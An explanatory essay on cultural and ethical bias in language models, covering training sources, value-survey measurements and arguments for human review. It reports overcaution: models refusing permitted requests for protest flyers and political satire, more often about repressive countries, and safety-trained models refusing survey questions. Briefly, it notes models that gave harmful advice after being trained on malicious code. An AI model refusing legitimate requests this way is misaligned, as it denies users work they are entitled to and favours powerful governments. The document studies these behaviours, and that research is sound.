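# Cultural and ethical bias in language model outputs, and human review for sensitive uses

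## What cultural and ethical bias in a language model means

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people in many countries ask them about family quarrels, job applications and illness. Answers to such questions rest on assumptions about what matters and who should decide, and the assumptions in a model's answers fit some societies better than others.

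In *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin (2026) describes a friend in Indonesia who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. The reply, in flawless Indonesian, advised him to put his own preferences first, communicate directly and consider cutting off relatives who would not respect his boundaries. Barkin, who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, recognized American assumptions in the advice, which centered on individual autonomy, whereas Indonesian social life tends to give more weight to consensus and family harmony. The friend also noticed the mismatch, but Barkin suspects that many users would not.

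This is one conversation, told second-hand, and some Indonesians might welcome the advice. It matters because it may be part of a pattern. Cultural bias is a systematic tilt in a model's outputs toward the values, norms or viewpoint of some societies over others. A model's wording depends partly on chance, and *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a model that was neutral on average could give a slanted answer on a particular occasion. Evaluators therefore have to ask many questions, many times, before concluding that a model is biased. The tilt need not be toward Western societies. Barkin cites research in which the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen tended to advise silence or indirect phrasing in a workplace disagreement, while Western models recommended a direct, private correction.

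Ethical bias is a systematic tilt in how a model weighs moral considerations when reasonable people disagree. The Indonesian advice, if it is typical, shows both cultural and ethical bias, because it ranks autonomy above family harmony, a ranking more common in some societies than in others. But the two can occur separately. Americans disagree about whether employers should make a special effort to recruit from underrepresented groups, and a model that always took the same side would have an ethical bias without favoring any one country. *JuICE* (2026), a study of cultural errors in model-written text, gives an example of cultural bias alone. A story set in Indonesia mentions the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but to an Indonesian reader the scent suggests funerals and ceremonies. The story is written as if for readers from elsewhere, though the error raises no moral question.

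### How developers make a model, in outline

The way developers build a language model helps explain why an answer in Indonesian can carry American assumptions. They build it in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. *Culture, Language, and Generative Language Models*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, compares the result to a grammar and a lexicon. It records how people use language, both rude and polite, and has no single voice.

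In post-training, developers train the model further on sample instructions with suitable responses, and ask people to rate alternative answers so that it learns to produce the kind they prefer. The column calls this "not a value-neutral process". Nearly everyone agrees that a reply should be polite and relevant, but cultures disagree about whether "Get the notes for me" is an ordinary request or a rude one, and post-training affects which view the model adopts. The column adds that most instruction sets are machine translations from one language, almost always North American English. Developers also increasingly look to post-training for improvements in ability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment. A model's leanings could come from either pretraining or post-training, and the predominance of English text in pretraining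 is an obvious possible source.

A prompt is the text that a user sends to a model. Companies that build products on a model often add a system prompt, which is a standing instruction on how to respond. When a prompt names no culture or viewpoint, the values in the answer are the model's default values. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) separates descriptive benchmarks, which compare answers with facts, from normative benchmarks, which compare answers with values that somebody has chosen. Anyone who disputes the chosen values can dispute the score, so a benchmark for ethical bias cannot by itself show whose values are right.

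The University of Puget Sound, where Barkin teaches, describes the outlook behind much chatbot advice as WEIRD: Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. The label refers to the societies that psychologists have studied most. It is a convenient shorthand for the way many models lean, according to surveys, but it covers countries, and people within them, that disagree about many things.

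### Wrong facts, unequal treatment and open opinions

A language model can have accurate knowledge of a culture and still show cultural bias, unlike a factual error, which more knowledge would fix. Barkin tested three chatbots on *malu*, an Indonesian word that dictionaries often translate as "shame" and that anthropologists describe as something closer to a shared awareness of one's place among others. A person may feel malu when speaking out of turn before elders. The models' definitions of the word included its social side, but when given a scenario that used it, all three treated malu as a private emotion, and one representative answer recommended self-reflection and confidence-building. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern more generally. They found that models often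 default to English-centric responses in other languages even though they contain local cultural information, and that explicitly mentioning the culture in the prompt brings out much more of it.

Sometimes a factual error is also a cultural bias. *Location Not Found*, by Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, presents a benchmark of 44 questions in 12 languages about laws, dates and measurements. The answers depend on the country, which the questions don't name, and the benchmark includes answers for 49 places. Suppose someone asks in Portuguese who the first president was and the model replies "George Washington". The reply is correct for the United States but probably useless to the person asking, and it shows that the model treats the United States as the default country.

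Fact-checking misses many cultural problems that fall between plain mistakes and biased assumptions. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, address these problems using a distinction from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that one eye closed; a thick description explains what the wink meant to the people involved. By extension, thin cultural errors are checkable mistakes of fact, while thick errors concern connotation, fit or missing context that a local reader notices. Qadri and colleagues developed the idea for AI-generated images, in workshops with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, and *JuICE* applies it to text. One of its examples is a story set in Bangladesh that puts the main character in a coffee shop, where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Bangladesh has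 coffee shops, so this detail is not false. The model has a cultural bias if it makes this substitution repeatedly, rather than just once.

Unequal treatment by race or sex is a separate kind of bias, and most fairness testing looks for it. Testers usually change a name and see whether the result changes. Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) ran that test on job interviews in *Invisible Filters*. They took 50 transcripts from Indian job seekers, swapped in names that signaled different genders, castes and regions, and had GPT-4o score each version. Caste and region made no significant difference, and small effects of gender disappeared in follow-up comparisons.

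The same researchers also found a difference that the name test could not have detected. With names and places removed, GPT-4o and a second model, Gemini Flash 1.5, both scored Indian transcripts lower than British ones on hireability, the impression the candidate made and storytelling. The hireability gap was about 0.44 points on a five-point scale after adjusting for sentence length, vocabulary and similar features. If the models were rewarding a British way of presenting oneself, this is a cultural bias that operates without any sign of who the candidate is. It would also be a form of unequal treatment, since it would put Indian applicants at a disadvantage. But the gap may have other causes. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British group was 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. The speech-recognition software may also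 have garbled some Indian answers. The study is stronger evidence of how the two problems can occur separately than of how large the cultural bias is.

Treating everyone identically does not guarantee fairness either. Wang and colleagues describe a shop that bans anything worn on the head. American law lets the shop refuse a job applicant's baseball cap but generally requires it to accommodate a hijab, so a model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong. The researchers reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. Current models do badly when the differences matter, and there is disagreement about why. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models may be able to recognize when differences matter but answer an easier question instead. Whatever the reason, a good score on the usual fairness tests is weak evidence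 that a model has no cultural bias.

An openly stated value judgment is different from a hidden bias. Readers of a newspaper editorial, for example, know that it takes sides. Barkin gives the example of Muslim viewers in northern Nigeria, who can reinterpret Bollywood films in light of their own values because they know the films come from elsewhere. A chatbot's advice, written in the user's own language and in a sympathetic tone, doesn't show where it comes from. If ChatGPT had introduced its reply to Barkin's friend as the approach an American therapist might take, he could have weighed it as an opinion.

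Regulators have begun to make a similar distinction. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission sought comment in July 2026 on a policy about companies that train models to "surreptitiously" produce ideological distortions in answers to factual questions. Fisher and colleagues include labeling among their remedies for political bias, but note that a label does not remove the harm that slanted content can do. A person who has no other source of advice may follow slanted advice even when the slant is disclosed.

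### Whether any answer could be neutral

Calling an output biased may presuppose that an unbiased answer exists. Fisher and colleagues argue that, in politics at least, there is none. A position halfway between left and right is still a political position, and the ideal of neutrality already favors certain values, such as tolerance and civility. Even a factual answer can seem to favor a position. If someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30%, the person may take the reply as an endorsement of 30%.

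The argument applies reasonably well to family disputes. A model could have listed every option for Barkin's friend and recommended none, but someone would still have had to decide what belonged on the list. Putting "stop speaking to them" beside "ask an older relative to mediate" already presents a break with the family as one ordinary choice among others. Still, some answers can be less slanted than others. Fisher and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and an answer that began with a question about what the friend's family would expect of him would have rested on fewer assumptions than the one he received.

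A model may show bias even by declining to answer. Evidence for this comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a July 2026 report by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content. In March 2026 the Board asked ten commercial models for protest flyers and satirical poems criticizing governments and leaders in ten places. The models refused 14% of requests about places where people may freely criticize the authorities, such as Chile and Britain, and 34% of requests about places that punish such criticism, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. The Board sent its requests in English from an Australian internet address, so the restrictive laws did not apply to the person asking.

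Together, those refusals give more protection to governments that jail their critics than to governments that don't, even though each one looks like caution on its own. Refusal rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% of the requests about permissive places and 30% of the others, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none. The Board used few prompts and could not determine the cause of the disparity. But the point about neutrality does not depend on the cause, or even on there being a disparity. GPT-5.2 refused almost evenly, at 23% and 24%, and Fisher and colleagues would reply that inaction still favors whichever side is already stronger. For example, a protester is worse off without a flyer than a government is.

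### The case for outside tests and human review

If every answer to a value-laden question assumes something, nobody can demand a model without assumptions. One can ask where the assumptions do serious damage and who is in a position to notice. A common line of reasoning goes like this:

1. A model's outputs carry cultural and ethical assumptions.
2. Models cannot reliably identify and criticize those assumptions themselves.
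3. Some decisions depend on the assumptions.
4. Those decisions therefore need tests from outside the model, and review by people.

These decisions arise in sensitive applications, which are uses where an output both affects a person's health, liberty, livelihood or rights and depends on a value judgment. Converting a dose from grams to milligrams doesn't qualify, because it affects health but requires only arithmetic. Neither does writing a wedding toast, which takes cultural judgment but at worst embarrasses the speaker. Scoring a job interview meets both conditions because it affects someone's livelihood and depends on a view of what a good candidate sounds like. The same model may do all three tasks, so sensitivity depends on the use rather than the model.

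The claim that models cannot reliably criticize their own assumptions is the one most likely to be revised as new evidence appears. Models did poorly in the *JuICE* tests, where none caught more than 48% of the errors that native speakers had found in stories, ideas and everyday advice, and they did worst on thick errors. But they improved when the researchers gave them a list of thick error types with examples. The tests also measured how well models find cultural mistakes in text, which is not quite the same as questioning the values behind a recommendation. The claim may turn out to be true only of some models and some methods.

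The reasoning also takes for granted that tests and reviewers will detect the assumptions that models miss in themselves, and that somebody will act on what they find. Rao and colleagues worry that recruiters who share the model's blind spots will find a low score reasonable. Barkin's friend noticed the odd advice because he knew how Indonesian families work. A recruiter in London who reads a low score for an applicant from Bangalore may have no comparable knowledge, and the score does not show whose idea of a good interview it reflects.

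## How training gives a model its cultural assumptions

Companies that sell language models reveal little about their training data, so outsiders can't look up where a model's assumptions came from. Instead, researchers search public collections of web text that resemble what the companies probably use, and they experiment on open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Some developers release both a base model, which has only gone through pretraining, and a post-trained version. Comparing the two shows roughly what post-training added. Several leanings that people tend to blame on the internet are weak in base models.

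### What the pretraining text contains

The most thorough work on pretraining concerns politics. In the Nature paper *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether governments that control their press also influence models they don't regulate. Five of the paper's six studies deal with China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department writes scripts that newspapers print.

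The first study searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text, for Chinese documents that share long runs of words with state-coordinated media. The media sample contained 530,694 scripted newspaper articles and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million web documents matched. This is 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer could not remove most of them by blocking official addresses.

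OpenAI and Anthropic may train on different text, so the second study looked for traces of state-coordinated media in their models. The researchers picked 20-word phrases typical of that media, gave each model the first ten words and checked how closely it reproduced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

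The third study tested Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta whose original training included very little Chinese. The researchers continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from the state-controlled press on similar topics, or general web text. They then gave every version the same post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The other two sets also made answers more favorable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

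In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine assistants, who did not know each answer's original language, chose the more favorable one. On questions about China, they picked the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On other questions, they picked it 52.8% of the time, close to chance. The fifth study, which used a language model as the judge, found the same tendency with questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

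The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Four GPT and Claude models answered questions about each country's leaders and institutions, in its main language and in English. In countries with less press freedom, the local-language answers tended to be more favorable to the government than the English ones. The pattern held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese for the comparison instead of English.

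Of the six studies, only the Llama experiment shows that state-coordinated text causes a model to lean toward a government, because it is the only one in which the researchers changed the training data and held the rest constant. Even so, the state material came last in Llama's training, and late examples tend to have more influence. The first two studies establish that the state material is present in training data. The fourth and fifth show that switching to Chinese changes the answers, but that could be because Chinese writing in general is more favorable to China. The 37-country result is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues argue that state influence is the explanation that best fits all six studies. Their argument is persuasive that the effect exists, but the size of the effect in commercial models remains unknown.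 The models in the paper are also old, though Waight and colleagues repeated the phrase-completion test, the Chinese-English comparison and the 37-country audit on newer ones for a companion website.

Other assumptions probably enter a model the same way political favorability does. Web text in a given language over-represents those who publish a lot and let anyone copy it. State outlets are often free to read, while some independent newspapers are suing to stop AI companies from using their articles without payment.

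### Leanings that appear in post-training

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) seems to contradict this. Bladon and Bent tested base and post-trained versions of seven small models from American, French and Chinese developers. Each model read short accounts of incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles so that a model would not score as biased merely for siding with defenders. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, pretrained mostly on Chinese text, showed no significant preference for or against China, but the post-trained version favored China at odds of about 18 to 1.

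Post-training moved the three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models toward it, so six of the seven families moved in the direction their developer's home would suggest. But a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight, and only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China. The results also don't fully support the paper's title. A base model has not been trained to answer questions, and a forced choice may not reveal a preference it has, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge.

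Their own figures allow for an effect of pretraining. All seven base models leaned slightly further toward China when the incidents were described in Chinese rather than English, as Waight and colleagues would predict. In the Llama experiment, the effect of the extra text persisted after identical post-training. The two papers are compatible if pretraining creates associations and post-training strongly affects which of them appear in the answers.

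A second study that compares training stages examines a leaning with no obvious political motive. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions about culture that name no place, such as what values shape family life. They translated the questions into 24 languages and told eight models to choose the place. The models chose a country where the language of the question is official between 43% of the time (Command R) and 78% of the time (GPT-4o mini). When they chose other countries, five of the eight mentioned Japan most, two mentioned the United States most, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the two equally often. In English alone, 10,560 answers contained 2,893 references to Japan.

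To find out when this begins, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues put the English questions to a separate group of open-weight models and scored how evenly each model spread its references across countries. Evenness fell after post-training in seven of eight pairs of base and post-trained models. Most of the post-trained models named more countries in total, but a larger share of their references went to a few countries.

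The OLMo family allows a finer comparison because its developers also release a version saved after supervised fine-tuning, the training on sample responses, but before the later stages of post-training. For OLMo 2 7B, evenness dropped from 0.84 in the base model to 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning, and finished at 0.64. For the larger OLMo 2 32B, it dropped from 0.77 to 0.65, then partly recovered to 0.71. So most of the narrowing came from the sample responses. Nobody has yet shown what in those responses favors Japan, and some of the difference may come from the test itself, since the base models had to complete a sentence instead of answering a question. Choosing Japan as an example also doesn't show that a model holds Japanese values.

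A model's cultural assumptions do not always match those of its home country. Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* that Western models prioritize autonomy and Chinese models prioritize harmony, and attribute the difference to both stages of training. But *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models with survey answers from three countries and found that none of the models was closest to the population of its home country.

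### Raters, written guidelines and safety training

Several choices developers make in post-training can each shift a model's values, including whom they ask to rate answers. In the usual method, a second model learns to predict which answers the raters will prefer, and the developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The language model therefore learns to avoid what the raters find rude or dangerous.

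*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) surveyed 4,309 people in 21 countries and found substantial regional differences in what they considered offensive. Much of the variation was correlated with how strongly people cared about purity and about protecting others from harm. *D3CODE* (2024), which seems to draw on the same pool of people, collected their ratings of more than 4,500 sentences and also linked regional differences to moral values. A company that hired all its raters in one region would therefore get different judgments about which answers are acceptable than a company that hired in several. These studies measured only the raters, so they don't show how different the resulting models would be.

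Outsiders can rarely check who the raters were. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reviewed collections of safety ratings and found that most do not report where the raters come from. Only eight collections reported both geography and demographic details such as age.

Written guidelines are a second source of a model's cultural assumptions. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document it calls a constitution. In the original version of the method, the model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. One principle is to prefer the response that most supports equality, but societies disagree about what equality requires within a family.

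Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 the 55 questions from an international survey on which countries differ widely. Its answers most resembled those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, with the United States the 14th closest match, and on most questions they were more extreme than any country's average. Removing the system prompt produced more refusals but did not change the values in the remaining answers, so those values probably come from training. The constitution may not be responsible, because pretraining or raters could have produced the same profile, and Pourdavood had no version of Claude trained without the constitution for comparison.

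An earlier experiment that Pourdavood describes gives better evidence that the content of a constitution matters. Huang and colleagues drew up a constitution from the views of about 1,000 Americans, and the model trained on it showed less bias on several measures than one trained on a constitution researchers had written. The experiment compared the two models directly, though all the participants lived in one country.

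Anthropic has since replaced the document. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, describes the constitution of January 2026 as a 79-page text that gives reasons for Claude's behavior as well as rules. It tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways, but governments and their critics often disagree about what is illegitimate. *Living constitutions* (2026) objects that the new version relies on its own ethical arguments, whereas earlier versions appealed to widely recognized authorities, and that this weakens its claim to speak for users. This is a fair point about legitimacy, but the change may matter less for cultural bias, because Anthropic also selected and weighed the earlier sources, which included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

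Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, can change the values a model expresses without changing what it has learned about a society. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on survey questions from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They looked closely at 29 questions on subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. When a model refused to answer, they used the probabilities it had assigned to possible first words to work out which point on the survey's scale it would have chosen.

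The hidden answers matched the public's average more closely than the answers models gave freely, scoring 0.718 against 0.690 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This was true of 19 of the 23 models that had undergone this kind of training. One OLMo model refused 9% of the sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, then 19% and 36% after two further stages. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose slightly and then held steady. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training often blocks cultural information without removing it.

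The gap between the two scores is small and may partly reflect differences between the questions models refuse and the ones they answer. It also disappeared on average when the researchers widened the set to 222 questions. Blocking doesn't explain every failure either. Models readily answered questions about gender equality but got the public's views wrong, which suggests that they had learned those views badly. Safety training doesn't have to cause frequent refusals. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions hardly more often than harmless ones and had the highest accuracy on the sensitive ones. Matching public opinion doesn't make a model right, and Zahraei and colleagues take no position on whether a model should express such views.

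### Whether harmful bias is built in

If post-training can change so much, developers might hope to train harmful bias away. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that they cannot. Resnik, who works at the University of Maryland, starts from a broad idea of bias as reliance on prior tendencies over the details of the case at hand. Such reliance is often useful. It becomes harmful when it draws on information that it would be wrong to use, such as a person's sex. The argument has four premises:

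1. Developers pretrain a language model to reproduce the patterns of human-written text, and they count it as better the more closely it does so.
2. A model that does this well also captures much of what lies behind the text, including the writers' prejudices.
3. Patterns of words alone give the model no way to tell prejudices from meanings or from harmless generalizations.
4. Later training cannot fix this, because developers must preserve most of what pretraining achieved, and because the people who give feedback have biases too.

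Resnik illustrates the third premise with three associations of the word "nurse" that look alike in the statistics of text. Nurses are health care workers by definition. They often wear blue at work, which is currently true and acceptable for anyone to use. They are also likely to wear a dress on a formal occasion, because most are women. But a guest at a party should not assume that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit.

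The first premise is true of pretraining more or less by definition, and the Llama experiment supports the second, because the model picked up a political attitude along with the wording. The third also holds for pretraining, but not for a finished model, because post-training supplies information about which associations are acceptable. Resnik replies that a model can learn to give unobjectionable answers without losing the underlying prejudice. He cites work by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in which models described African Americans in positive terms when asked directly but showed prejudice against text written in African American dialect.

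Much therefore depends on the fourth premise, and the evidence on it is mixed. Qwen's move from near neutrality to odds of 18 to 1 shows that post-training can change outputs a great deal, at least on some questions. It also fits Resnik's prediction that feedback replaces one set of biases with another. The refusals that Zahraei and colleagues studied fit the idea that post-training changes a model's visible answers but leaves what lies beneath them largely intact, though the hidden material was often more accurate than the visible answers. Post-training can also be powerful but imprecise. In an experiment that Resnik cites, researchers trained models to write malicious computer code, and the models then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

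These findings support a weaker conclusion than Resnik's. Developers cannot count on pretraining to leave prejudice out, and good answers to direct questions do not prove that later training has removed it. But the findings do not show that any particular bias must survive, or that the harm cannot become small. Resnik's proposed remedy, a new kind of model that separates the meaning of words from the patterns of their use, would leave part of the problem unsolved. If the tendency toward Japan comes from sample responses and Qwen's preference for China comes from its post-training, a redesigned model trained on the same material could acquire both.

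### Why a language is a poor stand-in for a culture

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) treats a model's skill in a language and its fit with the values of that language's speakers as separate questions, and the way developers train models gives good reasons to do so. The language of a prompt does have some effect, since models tend to choose a country where that language is official. But many people expect a model to adopt local values when they write to it in the local language.

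Pretraining text in a language reflects what people publish in it, which may differ from what its speakers believe. The scripted Chinese articles in CulturaX, for example, present the government's message rather than public opinion. Post-training can then teach a model to give similar advice in every language, particularly if the sample responses are translated from American English. That could explain why Barkin's friend received American advice in flawless Indonesian.

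Many languages are also spoken in several societies. Waight and colleagues limited their last study to languages concentrated in one country because they could not have separated one state's media from another's in a language such as Spanish. Zahraei and colleagues found that switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish made nearly every model's answers about the country in question less accurate, although the cause may be the models' weaker general ability in those languages.

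Prompting in Arabic also made the models distinguish less between Arabic-speaking countries. When the researchers asked about 14 of these countries in English, the models gave the same answer for all 14 on 46.5% of questions. In Arabic the figure was 66.5%, even though the surveys show that these populations differ. The prompts named the country, which had brought out local knowledge in the tests by Veselovsky and colleagues, but the models still gave nearly identical answers for Iraq and Sudan. ALLaM, a model trained specifically for Arabic, gave the same answer for all 14 countries on only 22.6% of questions.

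## Measuring a model's values with surveys and forced choices

Pourdavood could compare Claude's answers with German and Dutch answers because people in both countries had already answered the same questions. Most attempts to measure a model's values work this way. Researchers give the model a value survey, a questionnaire on beliefs and norms that samples of many populations have completed, and calculate which population's answers are closest to the model's. The result is a number or a point on a chart that is easy to quote, but there is a serious dispute about how much it reveals.

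### The World Values Survey and its map

The World Values Survey began in the 1980s and has about 250 questions on subjects such as religion, family and politics. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the largest non-commercial academic measure of cultural values, with 120 participating countries and territories. Researchers often combine its data with data from the European Values Study, which asks the same questions about cultural values in additional countries.

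The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the questions to map the world's values. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People in traditional societies tend to say that God is very important to them, that abortion is never justifiable and that children should learn obedience and faith more than independence. They are also prouder of their nationality and want more respect for authority. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression. People toward the survival end put security first, say they are less happy, are wary of trusting others, would not sign a petition and consider homosexuality never justifiable. Bangladesh is in the traditional and survival corner, and Germany is in the opposite one.

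The questions use different scales, so the answers have to be put on a common scale before they can be combined into a position. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), the researchers use the same simple method for countries and models. For each question, they subtract the average answer of all survey respondents and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. They flip the sign where necessary, so that a higher number always means a more secular or self-expressive answer, and then average the results for each axis. Tao and colleagues instead used the survey's own statistical method, which gives some questions more weight than others.

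### Hofstede's dimensions and forced choices

The other common questionnaire comes from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who described national cultures with six dimensions:

- Power distance is how far less powerful people accept that power is unequal.
- Individualism is the opposite of close integration into groups.
- Uncertainty avoidance is discomfort with the unexpected and the ambiguous.
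- Masculinity is a preference for achievement and assertiveness over cooperation and care for the weak.
- Long-term orientation is attention to the future over immediate results.
- Indulgence is the freedom that social norms give people to satisfy their desires.

Hofstede's survey has 24 questions, four for each dimension. The score for a dimension is D = a(Q1 − Q2) + b(Q3 − Q4) + C, where the Qs are average answers, a and b are fixed weights, and C is a constant that shifts the scale. The values of C needed to compare a model's scores exactly with countries' scores are not public, so researchers either set C to zero or compare only rankings.

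Twenty-four questions is a small set, and a model may have seen them in training. For *CDEval*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) therefore had GPT-4 write new questions, which they checked by hand. The benchmark has 2,953 questions about everyday situations, each with two options that represent opposite ends of a Hofstede dimension. A model's score is the share of its answers that favor one end. Because the way a question is presented can change a model's answer, the researchers used three question formats, put the options in both orders, and gave more weight to the formats in which a model answered consistently.

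Researchers tested 17 models in late 2023. GPT-4 chose the option with more power distance 24% of the time, compared with 54% for Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese model. But GPT-4's scores varied by subject, and it chose the cautious option in 59% of questions about wellness and 27% of those about family. The models that could be compared with people were closer to the average of rich Western countries than to the average of other countries. That comparison is rough because it divides Hofstede's national scores by 100 and treats them as shares of answers to questions written by GPT-4.

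A larger problem is that the forced choice produced preferences that GPT-4 usually did not express when it could answer freely. In a small follow-up, the researchers gave it ten questions from each dimension without the two options, and in about five of every six cases it discussed both sides and preferred neither.

### Five GPT models on the map

In the best-known study that uses the map, Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They asked each model the map's ten questions in English and told it to answer as "an average human being". For every model except GPT-3, they tried ten versions of this phrase, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", and averaged the results.

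All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. Every model leaned toward self-expression. The models differed more on the traditional-secular axis, where GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were relatively secular and GPT-4 Turbo was more traditional.

The researchers then tried cultural prompting, in which they told each model to answer as an average human being born and living in a particular country. They repeated this for all 107 countries and territories in their data. The average distance between GPT-4o's answers and those of the country in question fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For GPT-4 it fell from 2.69 to 1.65, while the two oldest models improved less. Depending on the model, the instruction brought answers closer to those of real people for 71% to 81%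 of countries.

These averages combine very different results for individual countries. When the prompt mentioned the country, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94, and its distance from Finland, which it had matched very well, rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Perhaps the model exaggerated what it had learned about Finns, though the study did not test this.

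Newer work has found the same general lean. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test on 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, four of them Chinese, were all in the self-expression half. However, the researchers asked all the questions in English, and the Chinese models might have answered differently in Chinese.

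### Calculating a distance, with an invented example

A position on the map reduces ten answers to two numbers. Another approach compares answers one question at a time, which also shows how much people within a country disagree. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the model's percentages come from asking it the same question many times. All the figures below are invented.

| Answer | Country A | Country B | Model | Model, options reversed |
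|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 40% | 5% | 15% |

A common measure of the difference between two sets of percentages is the total variation distance. If p is the share of one group that gave an answer and q is the share of the other, the formula is:

TV = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + |p₃ − q₃| + |p₄ − q₄|)

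The vertical bars mean that the sign of each difference does not count. The result is 0 if the two groups answered identically and 1 if they had no answers in common. It is also the share of answers that one group would have to change to match the other.

- From the model to country A: ½ × (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 0.20
- From the model to country B: ½ × (0.50 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.35) = 0.55

The model is much closer to A. When a researcher reverses the order of the four options, the model's answers change to those in the last column.

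- From the model to country A: ½ × (0.05 + 0 + 0 + 0.05) = 0.05
- From the model to country B: ½ × (0.25 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.25) = 0.35

The model is still closer to A, so the ranking of the two countries stays the same, but the distances change. The model looks like a fair match for A in one order and a nearly perfect match in the other, even though the question and the model are the same. The model's two sets of answers are 0.25 apart, which is more than its original distance from A.

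A weakness of total variation distance is that it treats a change from "strongly agree" to "agree" the same as a change from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Some researchers therefore compare average answers or give partial credit for close answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that most studies ask a model to pick an option or give a score rather than collect percentages from it, and a single pick doesn't show how evenly the model is divided.

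### Whether the answers survive a change of format

Researchers have observed the effect of reversing the options in real models. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words of the option, neither of which changes what a question means.

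To judge whether the resulting shifts were large, they compared them with the differences between countries. With all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation across countries was 0.114. Changes of format often shifted a model's answers by more than that, so reversing the options could make a bigger difference than moving from a typical country to another.

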